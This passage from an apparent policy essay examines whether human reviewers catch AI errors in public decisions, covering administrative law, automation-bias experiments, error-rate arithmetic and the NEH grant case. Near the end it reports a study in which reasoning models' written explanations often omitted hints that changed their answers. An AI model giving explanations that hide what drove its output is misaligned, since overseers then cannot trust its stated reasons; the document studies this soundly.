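Lavender's case also illustrates the rule against "fettering" discretion. An official with discretion may follow a policy but must be willing to make exceptions. In *British Oxygen* (1970), the Board of Trade had refused grants for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords allowed the refusal, provided the Board was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

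This rule is a problem for the view that reviewers must apply stated criteria and nothing else. If a statute gives an official discretion, a reviewer who only checks an output against the department's published policy could be acting unlawfully. The employment office that penalised Ms B for missing appointments would be open to challenge on this ground if the law had left it a choice about penalties. The rule does not apply where the statute sets the criterion and gives the official no discretion to fetter.

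### Automation bias in court

In *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023), Kazim and Tomlinson identify several ways automation bias could make a decision unlawful. An officer who follows a risk score and overlooks a doctor's letter may have failed to take account of a relevant consideration. If she uses a score for a purpose it was not designed for, she may have relied on an irrelevant consideration or made an error of fact. She could fetter her discretion by following the tool without reflection. She could also breach a duty to inquire if she relies on the tool so heavily that she does not learn enough about the case.

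When Kazim and Tomlinson wrote, the courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias. Kazim and Tomlinson expected some claims to be much harder than others. If a refusal plainly ignores the doctor's letter, the claimant can rely on that omission without proving what caused it. It is harder to show that officers have come to rely too heavily on a system, for example by refusing every case it marks as high-risk. The claimant would need detailed data on patterns of decisions, which the government may not have collected or published. The court would then have to assess technical evidence about a habit that may have developed gradually and that few officials would admit to.

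Mapping lets claimants bring the easier kind of claim more often, because a mapped refusal shows which documents the officer used. Claimants who receive a bare refusal have to argue about the officer's state of mind.

### The duty to inquire

The duty to inquire comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools, and the education secretary had approved the plan. After a local election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools. It had to select pupils for them before the school year began, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

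The House of Lords ruled against the minister. Samiul Huq explains that Lord Diplock considered two questions. The first was whether the minister had asked himself the correct question, which was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead. The law did not require the council's selection procedure to be satisfactory. The second was whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer that question. He knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

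Lord Diplock's first question is directly relevant to AI review. A housing officer who asks only whether a tool's forecast looks plausible has not asked whether the applicant is vulnerable, however long she spends on the file.

The duty to gather information is less strict. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a case about the reburial of Richard III, the court held that the decision about what to investigate, and how far, belongs mainly to the public body. A court will intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought it had enough information (the *Wednesbury* standard), not merely because more inquiries would have been sensible. According to Huq, the Court of Appeal added in *Balajigari* (2019) that the wider the body's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

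Samiul Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, a public body should also inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much it must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the output. A council might have to find out, for instance, whether the developer designed the tool to rank cases by urgency or to assess eligibility, and whether anyone had tested it on applicants like the council's own. The council could do much of this once, before using the tool, and share the results with its officers.

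Huq reports that Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that the *Wednesbury* standard is strict enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Craig suggests that courts should review decisions more searchingly if the AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that courts don't need a new standard, because as a body relies more on an AI system's recommendation, information about the system becomes more central and deciding without it becomes less rational.

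The disagreement matters most in borderline cases. Suppose a council buys a tool after reading the vendor's short summary of its accuracy. Some reasonable councils would have accepted the summary, while others would have commissioned a test. The council would probably win under the ordinary standard, but under a stricter one the court could decide for itself that the summary was inadequate.

Huq's approach would be easier for a court to adopt because it extends a familiar rule, but Craig's is better suited to bodies that don't know enough about AI to know what they should have asked. A test based on what a reasonable council would accept gives little protection if most councils have standards that are too low.

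### The high-impact label in the United States

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets AI policy across US federal agencies. It requires safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety. According to Froude, the safeguards include an assessment of the system's effects on privacy and civil rights, adequate training for the people involved, and a chance for affected individuals to appeal. Each agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them.

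The Department of Homeland Security has classified several tools as not high-impact, although the memorandum presumes that they are. The department said it did not fully rely on their outputs when making decisions or taking action. Froude calls this a loophole because an agency can nearly always point to a person who made the final decision.

Her argument is strongest for the border camera towers. The policy covers actions as well as decisions, so it can apply to a tower's alert even though the alert doesn't determine anyone's legal status. Agents can't watch the whole border, so they depend on the alerts. An encounter with armed agents can seriously affect someone's rights and safety.

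Froude also claims more broadly that people can't review an output independently because they can't unsee it. This argument is too broad, because if any influence made an output a principal basis for action, almost every tool would be high-impact and the word "principal" would have no effect. Records of how often agents act without an alert, or ignore one, would be better evidence of how much the department relies on each tool.

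The department's reasoning is also circular in effect. The department avoids the label by pointing to human review, and without the label, the memorandum doesn't require it to train the reviewers. The UK rules create a similar incentive, but in principle a token review doesn't count there.

### Stating the grounds

Older American law comes much closer to requiring mapping. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency that denies a written application must normally give a brief statement of its grounds. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that courts must judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, so its lawyers can't supply new ones later. In *State Farm* (1983), the Court required agencies to examine the relevant data and explain how the facts they found led to their choice.

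The Supreme Court was more specific about individual claimants in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which concerned people whose welfare payments New York had stopped. The official deciding eligibility had to rely solely on the legal rules and the evidence from a hearing. The official also had to give reasons and identify the evidence relied on, but did not have to write a full legal opinion. These requirements cover nearly all the elements of a mapped note. However, under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the procedure that the Constitution requires outside welfare termination depends on a balance of interests.

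A statement of grounds would not reveal every rubber-stamped decision, because an AI system can now draft reasons that cite the correct rule and the relevant evidence. A court reading those reasons may be unable to tell whether the official made any of the findings.

### Tests a reviewer can pass without applying a criterion

Suppose an officer reviews the unemployment claim of someone who resigned to look after a sick parent. She has the training and authority to change the result, and she reads the whole file, including the doctor's letter. She then approves the tool's recommendation to refuse because she thinks nobody should resign without another job to go to. She has made a real decision herself, but she has not asked whether the claimant left through no fault of their own.

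The table applies each test to her as if it governed the claim.

| Legal test | What it demands | Would she pass? |
|---|---|---|
| UK rule for the intelligence services | An opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision | Yes, and she could have left the file unopened |
| Article 22, EU GDPR, with the regulators' guidelines | Authority, competence and real consideration of the data | Probably |
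| Article 22A, UK GDPR, with the ICO draft | Meaningful involvement in each case, by a trained reviewer | Probably |
| Article 14, EU AI Act | The ability to understand, override and stop the system | Yes |
| M-25-21 | No set review; the safeguards depend on whether the output is a principal basis | She could help the agency avoid the label |
| Rules against delegating and fettering | A decision by the right body, with any discretion kept open | Probably, since she did not simply follow the tool |
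| *Tameside* | The correct legal question and enough information to answer it | No |
| US duties to state grounds | Reasons that connect the facts to the law | Not if she gives her real reason |

A reviewer can therefore comply with data protection law and the AI Act without applying any criterion. These laws mainly protect people from decisions that no human has considered, rather than from a conscientious official who applies the wrong test. Administrative law does address the wrong test, but usually only after someone brings a challenge. The claimant in this example would need to find out why the officer refused, and the officer could hide her real reason by signing the one the tool had drafted.

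## Whether reviewers notice wrong outputs

Most of these legal tests assume that a trained reviewer with the authority to change outputs will change the wrong ones. Reviewers can fail by accepting a wrong output or overriding a right one. A study that measures only one of these failures can't show whether review improves decisions.

### Risk scores in child welfare

In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of child welfare workers meet to decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 of these meetings, which covered 207 reports. The county let some teams, chosen at random, see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years. It told these teams to discuss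 the report and reach an initial view before they looked at the score.

Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. One called a score of 12 a "very neutral number". When the score matched the team's view, the team moved on, and the researchers found no case in which workers questioned it. When it didn't match, workers usually blamed the tool, saying, for example, that it relied too much on a family's history or did not account for the latest incident. Only two decisions changed because of a score. In both, the score was high, and the team looked further into a report it had meant to set aside.

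The researchers found no statistically significant link between scores and decisions, but they had so few reports that their estimate is imprecise. The estimate is compatible with a ten-point rise in the score increasing the odds of an investigation by nearly 80%.

These workers did not accept the scores automatically, but the study doesn't show that they noticed wrong scores, because the researchers did not test which scores were wrong. Workers correctly criticized the tool for not using the new report, but they also mistakenly expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the tool did not use criminal records. They questioned only the scores they disagreed with, so a team that had misjudged a family would not have questioned a score that was wrong in the same direction.

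Two larger trials found that scores can improve child welfare decisions. In *Better Together?* (2025), teams could consult a similar score for a random selection of 4,681 families. They did so in at least 73% of decisions, and the children's wellbeing improved. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Access to the score led supervisors to provide more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. The concentration of changes among high-risk children is consistent with the Douglas County transcripts, where only high scores changed a decision. These trials don't show whether officials catch a score's mistakes.

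A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a more direct test when it caused the county's child welfare tool to display some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that call workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers could compare the score with other information about the families. However, many of the errors were small, and the finding does not show that workers caught most of them.

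### Recommendations that discriminate

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose between the two in each pair. A third had no AI help, a third saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

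Participants were no less likely to follow the discriminatory system than the fair one. Participants without AI tended to favour women. Those using the fair system did not, and those using the generic system discriminated against women. The fair system did not reduce bias based on nationality.

Even when a system graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Both systems still shifted participants' choices on average, enough for some of the generic system's discrimination to carry over into those choices.

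The experiment also shows that a recommendation can be wrong in different ways. The researchers paid participants according to how well the applicant they chose had performed, and most would have earned more by always following either system. A recommendation from the generic system could therefore be a good forecast and still be discriminatory. A reviewer who looks only for bad forecasts has no reason to reject it. To recognize the discrimination, she needs a criterion that excludes gender and nationality. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for better guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also calls for going beyond human checks alone.

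Reviewers' prejudices can affect which outputs they accept. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this selective adherence. In one of their Dutch experiments, 904 members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The effect did not appear among 1,345 civil servants tested soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. None of the experiments found that people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert.

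In a US experiment, Green and Chen (2019) asked members of the public to predict defendants' behaviour with the help of a risk score. The participants were less accurate than the score alone, and they could not tell how accurate they or the score were. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that oversight can itself add errors and biases.

### Wrong answers from language models

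In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits that help people claim benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions, most of them difficult, about the rules for food benefits. A control group of 31 had no help, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance so they could set the chatbot's accuracy at levels from 53% to 100%.

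The suggestions raised average accuracy from 49% to 70%. To measure the effect of wrong suggestions, the researchers looked at 35 questions on which some caseworkers had seen one. Caseworkers with no suggestion got 38% of these questions right, compared with 73% for those who saw a correct suggestion and 18.5% for those who saw a wrong one. On the four easiest questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 75% to about 30%. Many caseworkers therefore missed questions that they would probably have got right on their own.

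Caseworkers also rejected good suggestions. Those whose chatbot was at least 96% accurate scored only 76%, although copying its answers would have given them at least 96%. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (correlation 0.04).

The researchers asked participants not to use outside tools such as Google, and an official who can look up the rule may do considerably better. These caseworkers also advise claimants rather than decide claims. The experiment is therefore good evidence about people judging answers from memory, but weaker evidence about reviewers who have the criteria and the file in front of them.

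Trials with doctors show a similar weakness even when participants could consult other resources. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers put deliberate errors into the advice offered to half of the doctors on three cases. This group's diagnostic score was 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after adjustment. The score covers all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three altered ones, the drop on those was about 28 points.

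Experienced reviewers seem to be misled by wrong outputs less often, but they are still misled. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

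The label on an output can also affect how well reviewers correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately inaccurate score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the correct mark if the score was labelled as an AI's rather than a person's. This is worrying for anyone who relies on reviewers to correct unjustified refusals.

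People may miss an error and still be sure they checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants used an AI agent for programming tasks. Some of the agent's work contained "silent defects", which caused no visible failure. Participants often missed these while feeling highly confident. They ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, or found evidence of it and misread it.

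Warnings about particular cases may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors received a language model's advice, which was wrong in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's average accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, although the confidence interval is wide (1.4 to 13.9). The ratings would be less useful for errors that all the models share, such as relying on a rule that has recently changed.

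### Why an override rate proves little

A count of overrides doesn't show whether reviewers changed wrong outputs or right ones.

Suppose that two offices each use a system that produces 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and that reviewers in each office override 50. In the first office, 40 overrides correct wrong outputs and the other ten turn right outputs into wrong decisions. Reviewers miss 60 errors and create ten, so 70 remain. In the second office, only five overrides correct wrong outputs. Reviewers miss 95 errors and create 45, so 140 remain. The override rate is 5% in both offices, but review reduces errors by 30 in the first and increases them by 40 in the second.

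An agency can tell the two offices apart only if it knows which outputs were wrong. It could ask experienced officials to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the output, or it could plant known errors among the files, as several of these experiments did. Planting errors in live cases would require a safeguard to stop a false refusal from reaching a claimant.

### When review reduces errors

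The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong. Let *s* be the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch and correct, and *q* the share of right outputs that they leave alone. Without review, the error rate is *p*. With review, the errors that remain are:

- the wrong outputs that reviewers miss, *p*(1 − *s*);
- the right outputs that reviewers change, (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

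Review reduces errors only if these add up to less than *p*, which simplifies to:

*ps* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

The left side is the share of cases that review corrects, and the right side is the share that it makes wrong. A reviewer who accepts every output has an *s* of 0 and a *q* of 1, so she does not change the error rate.

Suppose reviewers catch and correct 80% of wrong outputs and leave 95% of right ones alone, which is better than most reviewers in these experiments did. If 10% of outputs are wrong, 1,000 cases contain 100 errors. Reviewers correct 80 of these but wrongly change 45 of the 900 right outputs, so the total falls to 65. If only 1% of outputs are wrong, reviewers correct eight of the ten errors but wrongly change about 50 of the 990 right outputs, so the total rises to about 52. These reviewers reduce the number of errors only when more than about 5.9% of outputs are wrong.

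The caseworkers in Los Angeles were far below this standard. On the 35 questions, they answered correctly after 18.5% of the chatbot's wrong suggestions and 73% of its right ones. At those rates, having caseworkers review the chatbot's suggestions would reduce errors only if more than about 59% of the suggestions were wrong. The caseworkers did so poorly without the chatbot that it still clearly helped them, which shows that a tool can improve people's decisions even when their review makes its answers less accurate.

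*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which doctors working with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

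The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Each case has a right answer, which is often untrue for evaluative criteria.
- Overriding a wrong output produces the right decision. This is always true for yes-or-no cases, but an official who rejects a wrong benefit amount may enter another wrong amount.
- *s* and *q* stay the same when *p* changes.
- Every error costs the same.

The assumption that both errors are equally bad is often false. Refusing a home to a vulnerable person usually does more harm than housing someone who narrowly fails the test. Suppose the council reviews only its tool's recommended refusals, and 1% of these are wrong. With the same reviewers, review does more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is more than about six times as bad as a wrongful acceptance. A council could reasonably take that view, and might then review only recommended refusals.

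The formula shows what a right to an official's decision could cost in errors, but not whether applicants should have that right.

### More accurate systems

As a system improves, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs that they could wrongly change. If 1% of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, they must leave more than 99.2% of correct outputs alone to fix more errors than they introduce. Very few people are likely to be that consistent on difficult files.

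Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. In the mammogram study, the first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system before it made mistakes. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that people in his experiments came to rely on systems that gave direct answers. When those systems later gave wrong guidance, people were worse at spotting even obvious errors.

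A more accurate model limits the damage from missed errors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists worked with a model that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and they were more accurate with it than without it. Accuracy fell with AI help in 32 observations, and in 12 of those the researchers attributed the harm to pathologists adopting a wrong suggestion. These results are a good reason to use an accurate model, but they do not show that the pathologists corrected many of its mistakes.

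Concentrating review where errors are likely is a more promising approach. Suppose again that ten of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that an agency can pick out 40 cases containing eight of the ten errors. These might be files with a document the tool did not use, or cases under a rule that changed after the developer trained the tool. If the same reviewers look only at those 40, they correct about six errors and create about two. The total number of errors falls from ten to about five, compared with 52 if they review everything.

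This depends on finding the right 40 cases, because errors in the other 960 go uncorrected. The ICO's draft guidance does not accept spot checks, so if data protection law applied to those 960 decisions, the agency would also have to treat them as solely automated.

### Workload and incentives

The reviewer's skill is only one influence on *s* and *q*. Gaube and colleagues say that catching errors depends on how easy they are to detect, the reviewer's ability and whether the available interventions work. They also list time, resources and clear responsibilities among the conditions for effective oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

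Time matters because checking takes effort. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to outputs that are harder to verify. A reviewer with four minutes per file will probably skip the doctor's letter and override only when something looks obviously wrong. That would lower *s* but might raise *q*, since she would override less often overall.

The table compares two hypothetical reviewers. The careful one catches 80% of wrong outputs and leaves 95% of correct ones unchanged. The hurried one catches 30% of wrong outputs and leaves 99% of correct ones unchanged.

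| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Errors after careful review | Errors after hurried review |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 148 |
| 100 | 65 | 79 |
| 50 | 58 | 45 |
| 10 | 52 | 17 |

The hurried reviewer does better when the system is accurate, but only because she rarely intervenes. If the system suddenly got worse, perhaps after a change in the law, she would miss most of the new errors. An agency that judged reviewers by their results while the system was accurate could reward those least able to protect claimants from later errors.

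AI may not give reviewers more time even if it speeds up their work. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a multi-country survey, raises the possibility that rising expectations absorb productivity gains. If managers respond to faster summaries by assigning more files, reviewers will have no more time than before to check each one. Spatola argues that time pressure and productivity targets also lead reviewers to accept outputs routinely instead of scrutinizing them, because questioning the system takes more effort than it seems to be worth. His article is an opinion piece, and it does not separate the effect of workload from that of repeated use.

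Incentives can push reviewers to accept wrong outputs or to change correct ones. The Home Office requires officials to explain their decision only when they reject a recommendation, which discourages justified overrides as well as mistaken ones. If reviewers had a target for overrides, they could meet it by changing correct outputs. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision not to investigate "because of the score". That worry gives workers a reason to follow a high score even if they doubt it.

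Asking reviewers for equally short explanations of acceptances and overrides would remove the bias in the Home Office's rule. The effect of this change on errors is uncertain, because none of the experiments described here tested how changing reviewers' caseloads, targets or pay affects *s* and *q*.

### The effect of explicit criteria

None of these experiments isolates the effect of requiring reviewers to apply explicit criteria. In the closest, *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and whether the vocabulary suited the intended pupils. The experts first scored the videos alone, then saw an AI's score and explanation for each criterion and recorded how far they agreed. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones that an expert could detect from the video.

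The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points out on a five-point scale and 29% of those that were two points out. If each disagreement had led to an override, and each override of a wrong score had produced the right one, review would have reduced errors only if more than about 19% of the AI's scores were wrong.

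Experts who compared AI scores with written criteria, and who had the evidence in front of them, still missed more than half of the errors. The study can't show whether the criteria improved detection, worsened it or made no difference, because every expert used them and no comparison group gave only an overall verdict.

The Douglas County teams also used a structured procedure, which Eiermann and colleagues suggest may have discouraged deference to the scores. However, the study had no comparison teams without that procedure. The teams also discussed each report before they saw its score, and that order might explain their independence just as well.

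To test mapping, researchers would give officials identical files containing a known mixture of right and wrong outputs. They would randomly require half of the officials to state the criterion, the evidence and their finding before deciding. Both groups would need the same access to the rules and the files, and the same amount of time. Mapping takes longer, so the researchers could otherwise mistake the benefit of extra time for the benefit of explicit criteria. They would also need to report *s* and *q* separately, because officials who became more suspicious of every output could catch more errors and still make more wrong decisions.

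## Whether giving reasons by criterion produces judgment

A reviewer can write down a criterion, the evidence and a finding without having used any of them to decide. Her note may instead justify a result she had already accepted. In a US case about humanities grants, officials had written reasons for hundreds of cancellations, but a judge found no sign that they had checked whether the reasons made sense.

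### A rationale for each grant

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and libraries. In early April 2025, the government ended more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and grant holders sued, and on 7 May 2026 they won *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account.

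The President had ordered agencies to end funding connected with "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), among other subjects. NEH staff rated grants from the Biden years as high, medium, low or "not applicable". Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the President's executive office, then took over. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or on humanities grants before.

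One of them, Justin Fox, looked for more grants to end among those that staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and add an explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither official read the grant applications.

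Fox copied the answers into spreadsheets with a column headed "DEI Rationale". Each entry looked a little like a mapped note, with a criterion, a fact about the project and a conclusion, but many made no sense. ChatGPT linked restoring a Dutch colonial house in Albany to DEI because the work would celebrate the culture of the period. It answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a project in which West Texas veterans would read war literature.

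McMahon found no evidence that the two officials had done any "meaningful review" of these rationales. The government could not name one grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. A lack of overrides alone proves little, but the officials also had no definition to check ChatGPT's answers against and had not read the evidence.

Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chair, questioned the rationales, although nobody had told him that ChatGPT wrote them. He told Fox by email that if a rationale showed no DEI component, there was no justification for cancelling the grant, but he conceded that "it's your decision". The DOGE officials rejected his advice and sent termination letters over his signature, which McMahon called "a fig leaf". McDonald later testified that he had been the final decision-maker, but he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not.

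The letter she quotes gave no rationale for the individual grant. It said NEH was redirecting its funds to further the President's agenda. A historian who received it could not have learned that ChatGPT had linked her project to DEI, so she had no chance to dispute the link.

### What the judge decided

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. She held that it had violated the First Amendment by ending grants because of the viewpoints it saw in them and their association with the Biden administration. She also held that it had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by sorting grants by race, religion, sex and similar characteristics. Finally, she held that Congress had never given DOGE any power to end NEH grants.

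She did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which courts normally use to judge whether an agency's reasons are adequate. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that officials must review AI outputs, or how carefully.

McMahon's remarks on AI respond to a narrower argument, the government's suggestion that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. She replied that officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, so the classifications were the government's own. She also suggested that ChatGPT might have supplied reasons because it inferred that Fox wanted them. That is conjecture, and the words "at all" in the prompt could explain many of the yes answers without it.

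The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* listed the case as ongoing in late August. ACLS (2026), one of the scholarly associations that sued, told grant holders that the government must comply with the ruling during the appeal.

### Careful mapping to a bad criterion

Better mapping would not have made these cancellations lawful. If Fox had chosen a dictionary definition of DEI, read every application and written a page on each, the Dutch house would probably have kept its grant. But a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War, would probably still have lost its funding. When lawyers asked Fox about that film, he agreed with ChatGPT that it was DEI, because it was "focused on a singular race".

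McMahon said it mattered that officials had deliberately singled out grants for the ideas they seemed to express, not whether the classifications were coherent. More careful reviewers would have applied the same unlawful test more consistently.

The lack of a definition was a separate fault. Almost any humanities project relates to somebody's culture or identity, so two honest reviewers could disagree about most of the list and have no way to settle who was right. An evaluative criterion such as "vulnerable" also leaves room for disagreement, but the courts have spent years explaining what it means and which considerations are irrelevant.

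A mapped note should therefore identify the legal source of its criterion. In this case, the statute that created NEH directs it to support work that reflects the "diversity and richness" of American culture, including the culture of minority and tribal communities. An official who checked the statute for a rule against such projects would have found nearly the opposite.

### Reasons before and after a decision

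Even with a lawful and clear criterion, the effect of requiring reasons depends partly on when reviewers learn they must give them. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of the psychological research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, concluded that people think more carefully if they know before deciding that they will have to justify themselves, don't know what their audience wants to hear, and believe the audience cares how they reached their judgment. People who learn only afterwards that they must justify a decision tend to defend it, and people who know the audience's opinion tend to move towards it.

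A reviewer who fills in the form after clicking "accept" is therefore likely to use it to defend the output. The same may happen when the form comes first, if the reviewer knows that the manager dislikes overrides.

What people have to account for also matters. In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996), Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that people judged better when they expected to explain their procedure than when they expected others to assess only their results. This favours mapping, which asks for the procedure. However, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people in a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Holding a housing officer to account for accuracy is much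 harder because, unlike those participants, she has no instrument she can check to see whether someone is vulnerable.

Experiments on "choice blindness" give a stronger reason to distrust written explanations. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features that the face they had chosen did not have.

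Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg found something similar with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They secretly reversed some of the statements in a survey after people had answered it. More than half of the participants then argued, at least once, for the opposite of their original position.

A reason can therefore be sincere and specific, and cite real evidence, without having led to the choice. A reviewer who accepts the output "refuse" may then find true facts in the file that support a refusal and come to believe that those facts persuaded her. These experiments involved quick answers with little at stake, and an official who has spent an hour on a file might be harder to fool. But the participants had made an earlier choice they could have remembered, while a reviewer who sees the output first may never have formed her own view to compare it with.

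Researchers could test whether mapped notes have this weakness by giving two groups of officials the same file, which clearly supports one result, and showing the groups opposite AI recommendations. If both groups wrote persuasive notes for whichever recommendation they saw, the notes would be following the AI's output. If nearly everyone reached the finding that the evidence supports, the officials would have shown some independence. To tell whether mapping caused that independence, the researchers would also need groups that decided without writing notes.

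### When AI writes the explanation

A note connecting the relevant passage to the rule used to be evidence of some effort, because a person had to find the passage and make the connection. A language model can now write one in seconds. The reviewer then has to judge the model's argument, and a good argument for the wrong result is harder to reject than a recommendation without reasons.

In a test with 308 people, Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that people relied more on a model's answers when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). People relied less on wrong answers if the model also gave sources or if its explanation contradicted itself. Mark Steyvers, Heliodoro Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the answer was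 no more accurate (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2025).

The finding about sources supports one part of mapping, the link to particular evidence. But the link is useful only if the reviewer opens the document. An AI draft that cites "neurologist's letter, page 2" may reassure an officer who never reads that page.

An AI's stated reasons may also differ from whatever produced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to questions for two models. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, so those rates may not hold for current ones. The experiment still shows that a full and orderly explanation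 can omit the factor that decided the answer.

An officer should therefore treat drafted reasons as an argument to test rather than as a record of how the system reached its result. If the evidence in the file supports the argument, she can adopt it, much as a judge may adopt a lawyer's argument. The judgment is hers if she would have rejected the argument had the evidence clearly contradicted it.

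### Judging before seeing the output

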